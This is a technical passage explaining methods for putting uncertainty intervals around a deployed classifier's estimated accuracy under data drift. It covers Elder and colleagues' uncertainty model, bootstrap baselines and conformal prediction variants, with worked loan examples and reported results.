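The drift classifiers are three random forests, each an average of many decision trees. One forest uses the original columns, one uses derived features such as the base model's confidence, and one uses both. With equal numbers of test and production cases, an accuracy near 50% in telling them apart means the two sets look alike, and an accuracy near 100% means they hardly overlap. Every new production batch requires new drift classifiers.

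The proxy models are a logistic regression, a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Elder and colleagues train them on the same task and data as the base model. The proxies' predictions give another estimate of how hard the new cases are, which can help when the base model is overconfident.

More than half of the features, 45 of the 76, are distances between histograms. One takes a quantity such as the base model's confidence, sorts the test cases and the production cases into the same bins, and compares the shares $p_i$ and $q_i$ in each bin. With $P_i$ and $Q_i$ as the running totals of these shares, the three distances are

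$$D_1 = \max_i |P_i - Q_i|, \qquad D_2 = \sum_i \max(p_i - q_i, 0), \qquad D_3 = \sum_i \max(p_i - q_i, 0)^2.$$

In the two-bin loan example, 80% of the test loans and 40% of the production loans were high-confidence. $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both 0.4, and $D_3$ is 0.4² = 0.16. If the 40% shift had instead come from four bins, with each losing 10% of all cases, $D_2$ would still be 0.4 but $D_3$ would be 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. $D_3$ therefore distinguishes one large change from many small ones.

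Other features come from inside the performance predictor. If it consists of several models, one feature measures how much their average estimates differ, and another measures how much their estimates for individual cases differ. Suppose one model estimates a 90% chance that the prediction for the first loan is correct and a 70% chance for the second, while another model estimates 70% and 90%. Both models average 80% for the batch, so the first feature is zero. The second is 10 points because the two estimates for each loan are each 10 points from their average.

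Sixteen features describe the decision trees of one kind of performance predictor. They record how close the new cases lie to the trees' cut-off values and how often cases take each path. If 30% of test loans but 70% of production loans pass through a branch, the difference of 0.4 suggests that the predictor now relies on a part of the tree that was checked on relatively few test loans.

### The cost of a wrong width

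An interval can be too narrow to include the true accuracy or wider than necessary. Elder and colleagues charge for both faults. For scenario $i$ with error $\delta_i$ and half-width $u_i$, the total cost is

$$C_\alpha = \sum_i \Big[\alpha \max(\delta_i - u_i, 0) + (1-\alpha)\max(u_i - \delta_i, 0)\Big].$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the loss is 0.9 for each point by which the half-width falls short of the error and 0.1 for each point by which it exceeds the error. If the estimate is off by 4 points, a half-width of 2 points gives a loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while a half-width of 6 points gives a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A half-width of exactly 4 points would give zero loss, but nobody knows the error in advance.

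The best half-width for a group of similar scenarios is the $\alpha$-quantile of their errors, meaning the value that a share $\alpha$ of the errors do not exceed. For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.9$ and ten scenarios with errors of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 points share one half-width. Widening it from 5 to 6 points lowers the loss by 0.9 for each of the two larger errors and raises it by 0.1 for each of the other eight, a net reduction of 1.0. Widening it from 7 to 8 points lowers the loss by 0.9 for one error and raises it by 0.1 for each of the other nine, so the total loss no longer falls. A half-width of 7 points covers nine of the ten errors.

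For errors with a continuous distribution, the slope of the expected cost gives the same result:

$$\frac{d}{du}\,\mathbb{E}[C_\alpha] = -\alpha\,P(\delta > u) + (1-\alpha)\,P(\delta \le u) = P(\delta \le u) - \alpha.$$

The loss is lowest when $P(\delta \le u) = \alpha$, so minimising it with $\alpha = 0.9$ should give intervals that contain the true accuracy in 90% of scenarios like those in training.

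The uncertainty model is trained to minimize this penalty, called the quantile loss. It averages ten gradient-boosted models of 200 trees each, because Elder and colleagues found that ten gave steadier and more accurate results than one. They used fixed settings because tuning them made the results vary a lot with the random seed. The loss is different for each $\alpha$, so a 50% interval and a 90% interval need separately trained versions of the uncertainty model.

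Elder and colleagues train the model on 80% of the scenarios from other datasets. They use the remaining 20% to find a single number to multiply all the widths by. For example, if the raw half-widths are generally too small, a factor of 1.3 widens a half-width of 5 points to 6.5.

### Two ways to simulate drift

Elder and colleagues found it hard to obtain labelled tables with enough natural drift, so they created drift by choosing which cases go into each set. They used two procedures, both of which select cases by their features and not their labels, so every scenario is a covariate shift.

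The first procedure, linear-skew, splits a dataset in two at some value of one column. For the LendingClub loans, Elder and colleagues used the interest rate. The training and test sets take $R$% of their cases from the first part, where $R$ is the sampling ratio, and the production batch takes $(100 - R)$%. At $R = 50$ there is no drift, and at 0 or 100 the training and test sets have no interest rates in common with the production batch.

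Suppose the first part contains the low-rate loans and the test set has 1,000 loans. At $R = 90$, only 100 of the test loans are high-rate, although high-rate loans make up 90% of production. At $R = 99$, 10 are high-rate, and at $R = 100$, none are. In the LendingClub example, the accuracy estimates were very good except when $R$ was below 5 or above 90.

The second procedure, nearest-neighbours, simulates a group of people appearing or disappearing. It splits the data at random into source data and a production batch, then picks one case from one side, such as a young self-employed borrower. It then removes the 50% to 70% of cases on that side that are most similar, or least similar, to that borrower. Removing similar borrowers from the source data simulates a group that appears only in production. Removing them from the production batch simulates a group that has stopped applying. The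 procedure also removes an equal share of cases from the other side at random.

Elder and colleagues regard this second kind of drift as more realistic, so they kept it for testing and trained the uncertainty model only on linear-skew scenarios. They generated about 300 linear-skew scenarios for each of fifteen tabular datasets, and 9,000 nearest-neighbours scenarios in total. The datasets cover subjects such as bank marketing, phishing websites, forest cover, pulsars and network attacks. The base models were random forests and logistic regressions.

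The paper uses each dataset in turn as the target and trains an uncertainty model on the others. This resembles a lender buying a finished uncertainty model that was never trained on the lender's own data. The LendingClub loans came from two different quarters, so the paper could have included at least one test on natural drift, but it reports only tests on simulated drift.

### Four performance predictors

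Elder and colleagues put intervals around the accuracy estimates of four performance predictors. Each predictor estimates accuracy by averaging the estimated probability that each prediction in the batch is correct. The table gives the average error of these accuracy estimates in percentage points. The last column gives the AUROC under linear-skew drift, which measures how well each predictor ranks correct predictions above errors.

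| Performance predictor | Error, linear-skew | Error, nearest-neighbours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned confidence | 4.38 | 3.01 | 0.73 |
| Ten random forests | 4.04 | 2.94 | 0.78 |
| Boosted trees with dropout | 4.70 | 3.73 | 0.77 |
| Error predictor | 3.84 | 2.78 | 0.79 |

The binned method is the two-bin calculation from the loan example with bins 0.1 wide. The error predictor combines gradient-boosted trees with a logistic regression. Its inputs include the base model's confidence, the confidences of the three proxy models, and two measures of how unusual a case is compared with the training data. The extra information lowered the average error by only about half a point under linear-skew drift.

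The other two are variants of the error predictor that estimate their own uncertainty. One trains ten forests on different parts of the test set and measures how much they disagree. The other makes ten predictions for each case, leaving out a random part of its trees each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. Both were less accurate than the plain error predictor. Elder and colleagues see an advantage in a separate uncertainty model because it lets developers keep the most accurate predictor even if that predictor doesn't estimate its own uncertainty.

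### Simpler intervals for comparison

The uncertainty model had to compete with simpler ways of setting a width:

- The standard error of the average probability in the batch.
- A bootstrap interval, which recalculates that average on many random resamples of the batch and measures how much it varies.
- The predictor's own uncertainty, averaged over the batch. For the binned method, this is the standard error of the accuracy in each bin.
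- One fixed width for every batch.

With 1,000 test loans in the two-bin example, the standard error is 0.7 points for the 800 high-confidence loans and 3.5 points for the 200 low-confidence ones. For a production batch that is 40% high-confidence, the weighted average of these standard errors is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.4 points. Assuming normally distributed errors, a 90% interval has a half-width of 1.645 × 2.4, or 3.9 points. If the low-confidence borrowers have become harder to judge, as in the earlier example, the estimate is off by 9 points.

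Elder and colleagues tested the first three methods in two versions. The first uses the normal approximation above, and the second multiplies the widths by a constant that minimises the cost on simulated drift from other datasets. The fixed width also comes from those simulations. The second version is the fairer comparison because it lets the simple methods use the same examples as the uncertainty model.

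### Results

The costs below are averages over ten values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.95. Elder and colleagues report them in the appendix, with a 95% range for each. "Best scaled method" is the simple method with the lowest cost after fitting to simulated drift.

| Type of drift and predictor | Ordinary bootstrap | Fixed width | Best scaled method | Uncertainty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-skew: binned confidence | 2.38 | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
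| Linear-skew: ten forests | 2.06 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 1.24 |
| Linear-skew: trees with dropout | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.86 | 1.38 |
| Linear-skew: error predictor | 1.89 | 1.83 | 1.77 | 1.33 |
| Nearest-neighbours: binned confidence | 1.59 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| Nearest-neighbours: ten forests | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Nearest-neighbours: trees with dropout | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| Nearest-neighbours: error predictor | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 0.97 |

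In the published version of Elder and colleagues' paper, the main table lists a cost of 1.13 for the scaled bootstrap with binned confidence under linear-skew drift, which would beat the uncertainty model, but the appendix lists 2.13. The appendix figure must be right, because the scaled bootstrap and the scaled standard error have the same cost in every other row, and the scaled standard error's cost in this row is 2.13.

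For comparison, having no interval (a half-width of zero) costs $\alpha$ times the error. The average $\alpha$ is 0.725 and the error predictor's average error under linear-skew drift is 3.84 points, so this would cost about 2.78. The ordinary standard error costs only slightly less, at 2.41. A fixed width reduces the cost to 1.83, and the uncertainty model reduces it to 1.33.

A single fixed width learned from other datasets beat the ordinary bootstrap in all eight rows. The bootstrap uses the lender's actual batch but measures only sampling error, while the fixed width reflects how wrong such estimates have been under drift. Scaling the standard error by a constant worked about as well as the fixed width. It scored 1.77 against 1.83 with the error predictor and 2.13 against 2.11 with binned confidence, where lower is better. Sampling error is therefore a poor guide to which batches have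 bad estimates.

The uncertainty model had the lowest cost in every row. Its cost was 20% to 26% lower than that of the best scaled method under linear-skew drift and 12% to 16% lower under nearest-neighbours drift. The 95% ranges of the two methods do not overlap in any row. However, the thousands of scenarios come from only fifteen datasets, so these ranges may understate how much the result would vary on a new dataset.

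The smaller gain under nearest-neighbours drift has two possible causes. The uncertainty model had no training examples of that drift, and the drift was milder, with smaller errors for any method to anticipate. Training an uncertainty model on nearest-neighbours scenarios would have helped to separate these causes, but Elder and colleagues did not report doing so. One result suggests that the training drift was too severe. With the ten forests, intervals based on the predictor's own uncertainty had a cost of 1.14 before scaling and 1.17 after it, so a factor fitted to linear-skew drift made them slightly worse, probably by making them too wide.

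The method with the best accuracy estimates did not always produce the best intervals. Under linear-skew drift, the ten forests had larger errors on average than the error predictor, but their intervals scored better (1.24 against 1.33, where lower is better). Their errors were easier to anticipate, perhaps because disagreement among the forests is a useful warning. The error predictor suits a lender who only wants an estimate, but one who acts on the lower end of the interval might do better with the forests.

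### Which features matter

Elder and colleagues also trained the uncertainty model on subsets of its features, using the error predictor and $\alpha = 0.9$. The costs in the table are relative to the full model, so 1.16 means a 16% higher cost.

| Features used | Number | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 1.00 |
| Only from drift classifiers | 12 | 1.16 |
| Only from proxy models | 22 | 1.21 |
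| Only from the performance predictor | 25 | 1.25 |
| Only from the base model | 14 | 1.30 |
| Only internal values of the models | 22 | 1.05 |
| Only histogram distances | 45 | 1.07 |
| Only the size of bootstrap intervals | 2 | 1.32 |
| Only simple summaries of predictions | 7 | 1.33 |

The drift classifiers are the most informative single source, even though they supply only 12 features. The two bootstrap features measure little more than sampling error, so their cost of 1.32 is a reasonable baseline. Drift classifiers alone achieve half of the full model's improvement over that baseline. The other sources do nearly as well, which suggests that much of their information overlaps.

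The histogram distances alone come within 7% of the full model, and developers can compute them without access to the performance predictor's internals. This is useful because the internal features depend on the predictor's design, while Elder and colleagues present their method as suitable for any performance predictor. If a predictor outputs only its estimates, the method would have to rely mostly on the distances.

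### Limits of the intervals

Like the estimates, the intervals don't respond to a pure concept shift, because every feature describes inputs or model outputs. If familiar kinds of applicants start to default more often, the batch's features still resemble those of the $R = 50$ scenarios, in which nothing had changed and the estimates were good. The uncertainty model therefore gives a narrow interval around an accuracy estimate that is too high.

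The paper reports its results as costs, which do not determine coverage. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and an error of 4 points, half-widths of 3 and 13 points both have a cost of 0.9, but only the wider interval contains the true accuracy. One monitor could therefore have 0% coverage and another 100% at the same average cost. Minimising the cost should bring coverage close to $\alpha$ on scenarios like those in training, but the paper does not report how often its 90% intervals contained the true accuracy. The method also lacks the mathematical guarantee of coverage that conformal methods have when their assumptions hold.

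Elder and colleagues advise choosing training datasets from the same field as the target, with a similar number of classes and features. The base models in the training scenarios should also be the same type as the deployed model. A lender that uses a neural network would need to generate new scenarios with neural networks, because the experiments covered only random forests and logistic regression. For images or text, developers would also have to replace the proxy models and many of the features.

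### Bootstrap intervals for language tasks

Intervals that reflect only sampling variation also failed in a different setting. In *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied how well one can predict the result of an experiment without running it, such as how well a translation system would work for a pair of languages with little data. Their predictors use features of the languages, datasets and systems, and learn from the scores of earlier experiments. This task differs from monitoring a deployed model on a new batch, but both require putting a range around a predicted score.

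To obtain the interval, Ye and colleagues resample the records of earlier experiments many times and train a new predictor on each resample. They take the middle 90% of the resulting predictions as a 90% interval, then check how often such intervals contain the actual score.

The table shows results for two boosted-tree predictors, XGBoost and LightGBM. Translation scores are in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The error is the root mean square error, and the width is the highest resampled prediction minus the lowest.

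| Task and predictor | Error | Full width | Actual scores inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: XGBoost | 2.46 | 5.55 | 81% |
| Translation: LightGBM | 2.39 | 3.01 | 44% |
| Labelling parts of speech: XGBoost | 7.32 | 17.61 | 82% |
| Labelling parts of speech: LightGBM | 7.67 | 12.90 | 34% |
| Finding names in text: XGBoost | 0.055 | 0.093 | 75% |
| Finding names in text: LightGBM | 0.059 | 0.093 | 50% |
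| Splitting Chinese text into words: XGBoost | 0.021 | 0.045 | 77% |
| Splitting Chinese text into words: LightGBM | 0.041 | 0.029 | 46% |

Even the full range of predictions, which should contain nearly every score, missed 18% to 66% of them. Two other predictors, which fill in missing entries in a large table of scores, were also overconfident. One predictor's ranges contained 85% of the scores for Chinese text but were more than twice as wide as XGBoost's.

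The intervals are too narrow because resampling measures only how much the prediction depends on the choice of past experiments. It leaves out the variation of actual scores around even a good prediction, and any error that all the resampled predictors share. If XGBoost's errors in predicting translation scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.46, a 90% interval would need to be about 8.1 BLEU points wide, but the full range of its resampled predictions averages only 5.55.

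LightGBM was slightly more accurate than XGBoost for translation, yet its intervals contained barely half as many of the actual scores. Ye and colleagues conclude that an accurate predictor need not have well-calibrated intervals. Elder and colleagues' comparison of the ten forests with the error predictor also suggests this. Ye and colleagues measured the overconfidence but did not correct it. The scaling that Elder and colleagues used could correct it, but finding the right factor would require a separate set of past experiments.

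### Later work

Little has been published on the method since 2021, and no independent group appears to have tested it on natural drift. IBM applied for a patent in April 2020, before the paper came out, and received it in May 2024 as *Generating performance predictions with uncertainty intervals* (Arnold, Elder and colleagues, 2024). The patent adds no evidence that the intervals work in practice.

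*Uncertainty Quantification for Rule-Based Models* (2022) cites the paper only as related work. It points out that the paper's intervals apply to whole datasets, whereas its own goal is to estimate the uncertainty of single predictions. Pham and colleagues do not cite the paper, although they too wanted calibrated intervals for estimated accuracy.

Most research on performance prediction still focuses on the estimate itself. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), for instance, scores methods by the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy. This measure does not reward a method for identifying which of its estimates are unreliable.

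Another approach, prediction-powered inference, estimates uncertainty from a few new labels instead of simulated failures. It estimates a quantity from a model's predictions on many unlabelled cases, then corrects the estimate using a small labelled sample. Suppose the predictions imply an accuracy of 86% on 10,000 loans. On 200 labelled loans from the same population, they imply 85%, but the true figure is 79%. Subtracting this 6-point error from 86% gives a corrected estimate of 80%, and the variation within the two samples gives its margin of error.

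*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to covariate shift and to measures such as AUROC and the false alarm rate. Unlike the uncertainty model, its estimators have theoretical guarantees, but they need labelled cases. The uncertainty model works without labels from the production batch, which matters most in fields such as lending, where labels take years to arrive.

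## Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Elder and colleagues' intervals have no coverage guarantee. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, adds a calibration step that provides one, as long as one condition holds. It works with any model that predicts a number. The steps are the same for single loans and whole batches, but they are easiest to follow for single loans.

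### Split conformal prediction

The split version is the simplest to compute:

1. Train the base model on one part of the labelled data.
2. Run it on the other part, the calibration set of $n$ cases, and record the size of each error, $s_i = |y_i - \hat{y}(x_i)|$.
3. Sort these errors and take the one with rank $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat{q}$.
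4. For each new input $x$, give the interval from $\hat{y}(x) - \hat{q}$ to $\hat{y}(x) + \hat{q}$.

Suppose a model predicts how many dollars a borrower will repay, and its errors on nine calibration loans are $40, $60, $90, $120, $150, $200, $320, $440 and $720. For a 90% interval, $k$ is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the half-width is the largest error, $720. A borrower with a predicted repayment of $5,000 gets an interval from $4,280 to $5,720. For an 80% interval, $k$ is 8 and the half-width is $440.

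The condition is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if someone reorders them. With $Z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and for every reordering $\pi$,

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Z_{\pi(n+1)}).$$

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Loans from 2013 and a loan from 2016 are not, if borrowers have changed in between. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a short proof that exchangeability implies

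$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(|y_{n+1} - \hat{y}(x_{n+1})| \le \hat{q}\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal. The argument uses only ranks. If the ten loans are exchangeable, the new loan's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It exceeds the largest of the other nine only if it ranks tenth, which has a probability of 10%.

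The guarantee holds even when the base model is bad, but the intervals are then wide. It also holds for small calibration sets, down to a limit. With only eight loans in the calibration set, a 90% interval requires the ninth smallest error, but there are only eight errors, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide.

### Scaling the interval with an error predictor

The basic method gives every borrower the same width. An error predictor can improve on this by estimating how large the base model's error will be for each input. In the normalised version, developers divide each calibration error by the predicted error $e(x_i)$, take the quantile of these ratios, and multiply it by the predicted error for the new input:

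$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}(x_i)|}{e(x_i)}, \qquad \hat{y}(x) \pm \hat{q}\, e(x).$$

Suppose five of the nine calibration loans went to salaried borrowers, who are easy to predict, and four to self-employed ones, who are hard.

| Borrowers | Predicted error | Actual errors | Ratios | 90% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | $100 | $40, $60, $90, $120, $150 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.8 × $100 = $180 |
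| Self-employed | $400 | $200, $320, $440, $720 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.8 | 1.8 × $400 = $720 |

The ninth smallest ratio is 1.8, so a salaried borrower gets an interval of ±$180 and a self-employed one ±$720. The average half-width over the nine loans falls from $720 to $420.

A bad error predictor can widen the intervals, but it does not break the coverage guarantee. If its estimates are all ten times too small, the ratios are ten times larger and the intervals stay the same. If it confuses the two groups and predicts $400 for salaried borrowers and $100 for self-employed ones, the largest ratio is 7.2. Self-employed borrowers still get ±$720, but salaried ones now get ±$2,880. Coverage is still at least 90% as long as the error predictor did not learn from the calibration loans, because the ratios are then as exchangeable as the errors were.

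*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) points out that developers usually build this version by training the error predictor on the base model's own training errors. Those errors are too small, so the predictor's estimates adapt less to hard inputs than they could. A lender with plenty of data could train the predictor on a third, separate part of the data. Scaling can also widen the intervals when all inputs are equally hard, because the error predictor then adds only noise.

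### Correcting learned interval ends

Romano and colleagues propose learning the two ends of the interval directly. Conformalized quantile regression trains one model to predict a low quantile of the outcome, such as the 5% quantile, and another to predict a high one, using the quantile loss. On the calibration set, the score is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the learned ends $l(x)$ and $u(x)$:

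$$s_i = \max\big(l(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - u(x_i)\big).$$

The score is negative when the outcome is inside the learned interval. The final interval runs from $l(x) - \hat{q}$ to $u(x) + \hat{q}$. If the learned interval runs from $4,600 to $5,200 and $\hat{q}$ is $50, the final interval runs from $4,550 to $5,250. If the learned intervals are generally too wide, $\hat{q}$ is negative and the correction narrows them.

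Romano and colleagues compared the methods on eleven datasets with 20 random splits each. The table shows their results for neural networks with 90% intervals. Widths are multiples of the outcome's average size.

| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Scaled by an error predictor | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Learned ends, no correction | 1.49 | 88.51% |
| Learned ends with correction | 1.40 | 90.05% |

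The corrected intervals are narrower than the uncorrected ones partly because Romano and colleagues also tuned which quantiles the models learned. In other experiments they cite, the coverage of uncorrected networks ranged from the intended 95% to well below 50%, depending on the networks' settings, although the uncorrected networks look almost good enough here.

Conformal direct prediction, a closely related method, fits a quantile model to the errors of a point prediction and then calibrates that model. The method is very similar to an uncertainty model. *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) proves that conformal direct prediction has the same coverage guarantee.

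### An average over inputs

The guarantee applies to average coverage over all inputs, so some groups can have much lower coverage than others. Suppose 80% of applicants are salaried and 20% are self-employed, and their intervals have 97.5% and 60% coverage, respectively. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, the guaranteed level. If the salaried share then falls to 40%, overall coverage drops to 75%, even though nothing has changed within either group.

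A lender can obtain the guarantee for each of a few groups by calibrating them separately, with at least nine calibration loans per group for a 90% interval. It cannot do this for every input, because an exact combination of income, debt and age almost never occurs twice, so there are no past errors for that combination. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method that guarantees coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution, must give intervals of infinite expected length wherever inputs vary continuously. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an intermediate goal, which is coverage among all inputs with the same predicted error quantile.

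The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration loans, a particular lender's coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. With 1,000 loans, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

### Weighting by the new inputs

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, but it doesn't always lower coverage. In an example in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the new inputs are easier than the calibration inputs, so coverage rises from 90% to 94.6% and the intervals are 18% wider than necessary. A lender is usually more worried that the new inputs will be harder and coverage will fall.

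Under covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration error by $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, the same ratio of new to old input densities that corrects accuracy estimates. The new input's own weight goes to an error of infinite size, because its true error is unknown. Each calibration error then has the probability

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

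and $\hat{q}$ is the smallest error at which the running total of these probabilities reaches $1-\alpha$.

This example reuses the nine loans with unscaled errors and the weights from the earlier reweighting example, 1.6 for self-employed borrowers and 0.4 for salaried ones. For a new self-employed applicant, the weights, including the applicant's own, add up to 5 × 0.4 + 4 × 1.6 + 1.6 = 10, so each self-employed loan has a probability of 16% and each salaried one 4%. Errors up to $440 have a total probability of 68%, and including the $720 error raises it to 84%. The 80% interval therefore widens from ±$440 to ±$720. A 90% interval is infinite because the nine loans total only 84%, so in practice the system withholds its answer.

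Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a simulated covariate shift. Over 5,000 trials, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of test points on average. Weighting with the true ratios gave 90.8%, and weighting with ratios estimated by a classifier gave 91.0%. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more from trial to trial than coverage without a shift, because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

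Small effective samples are also the main reason for withheld answers. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) applied weighted conformalized quantile regression to seven engineering datasets. Under a moderate covariate shift, the answer rate was at least 99% where the effective sample size was above 120, but only 46% where it was 12 and 24% where it was 7. Using the true ratios on six of the datasets did not raise the answer rate, which was 72%, compared with 74% for estimated ratios.

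Other methods give up some precision to cover more kinds of shift. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows for any shift within a distance that the user must choose. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on new cases labelled with the help of the model's own predictions. This reduced the loss of coverage in image classification but produced larger sets of possible classes. The guarantee in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) also needs no labels for calibration, but it depends on the model's accuracy, which is what a monitor is meant to estimate.

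### Adapting as labels arrive

If labels arrive after each prediction, the system can correct its intervals as it goes. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the level $\alpha_t$ that it uses at step $t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

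This guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, not even exchangeability. *SPLICE* (2026) restates it for a version of the method that keeps $\alpha_t$ between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. After $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1-2\varepsilon)/(\gamma T)$. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1 point after 10,000.

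These limits are for the worst case, and actual coverage is usually closer to the target. But a long-run average guarantees little about any one week. Giving an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would also meet a 90% target, though the intervals would be useless. The method suits forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand much better than predictions about loans. Loan labels take years to arrive, so a lender whose intervals are too narrow will issue many more like them before it finds out.

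### Coverage measured under real shift

Recent tests on real data show that coverage can fall far below the target while interval widths change little. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) uses conformalized quantile regression to produce 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel. Coverage was 91.0% on a random split, 83.1% on new grades of steel, 76.1% on new families, and 37.6% on data from new sources. The average width was 378 megapascals on the random split and 412 on new sources, so an engineer could hardly have detected the drop in coverage from the widths alone.

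Lawal and colleagues compared twelve methods, including the four conformal ones below, using 95% intervals. In the overlapping shift, new cases cluster at one end of a variable, such as air temperature, but stay within the range the source data cover. In the severe shift, new cases lie beyond the source data or come from a different regime, such as a new type of engine fault. Interval widths are shares of the outcome's full range.

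| Method | No shift | Overlapping shift | Worst group, overlapping shift | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, fixed width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Normalised | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted quantile regression | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of answered cases | 36% |

Weighting gave the best coverage, but under severe shift it answered only 15% of cases on average. On concrete older than any in the source data, it answered 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. The normalised version scales its intervals by a Gaussian process model's uncertainty, which increases far from the training data. It had the highest coverage of the methods that always answer, mainly because its intervals spanned two thirds of the possible range.

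The first two methods used decision trees, which predict a constant beyond the edge of their training data. In a dataset on buildings' heating needs, conformalized quantile regression learned from designs with up to 25% glazing. For designs with 40% glazing, it still predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre. The true average was 25.4, and its coverage was 4%. Elder and colleagues' uncertainty model also consists of trees, so its half-widths would probably stop growing once a shift became more severe than those in its training scenarios.

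The dataset closest to ordinary monitoring comes from an air-quality sensor on an Italian street. Models trained on data from before December estimated carbon monoxide levels through the winter. The monthly coverage of conformalized quantile regression was between 86% and 93% from December to March, a much milder failure than those above. The change in the data was largely a concept shift, which weighting cannot correct.

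Lawal and colleagues also found that coverage can fall without any shift. Their simulated aircraft engine data had many measurements from each engine. When they chose calibration rows at random, the base model had already been trained on other rows from the same engines, so the calibration errors were too small. Coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 points lower than when they set aside whole engines for calibration, and the intervals were 10% to 30% narrower.

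### Whole batches as calibration points

A conformal interval around the accuracy of a batch requires each calibration point to be a whole batch with a known accuracy $a$ and an estimate $\hat{a}$. *Conformalized Interval Arithmetic with Symmetric Calibration* (2024) describes the same idea for sums over groups of cases. Accuracy is such a sum, the number of correct predictions, divided by the batch size.

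Elder and colleagues' scaling factor for the half-widths is already close to a normalised conformal method. To get a normalised conformal interval, they would divide each held-out scenario's actual error by its predicted half-width $u$ and use the conformal quantile of these ratios as the factor. If the quantile were 1.5, an estimate of 84% with a predicted half-width of 6 points would get an interval from 75% to 93%.

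The guarantee requires the calibration scenarios to be exchangeable with the lender's next batch. One obstacle is that many scenarios come from the same dataset, just as many measurements came from the same engine. If one of Elder and colleagues' fifteen datasets is the target, fourteen remain. A 90% interval needs at least nine of those for calibration, which leaves at most five to train the uncertainty model.

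*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for this situation. The method takes a high quantile of the errors within each environment, such as a dataset or a hospital, and then a high quantile of those values across environments. With a probability of at least 90%, the intervals have at least 90% coverage in a new environment. With nine calibration datasets, the half-width is the largest of nine high quantiles, and Duchi and colleagues found in their experiments that the method can be conservative. The method also assumes that the lender's data are exchangeable with the other datasets, which is hard to defend when those describe pulsars and plots of forest.

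The more serious obstacle is that the lender's real drift may differ from the simulated calibration scenarios. Suppose 80% of real shifts resemble the simulated ones, and the other 20% are concept shifts so large that the interval always misses. Coverage is then 0.8 × 90% = 72%, and more simulations would not change it. Weighting the scenarios by how much more common each type is in reality than in simulation would not solve this either. Estimating those weights would take many real batches, and a concept shift may not show up in a scenario's features at all.

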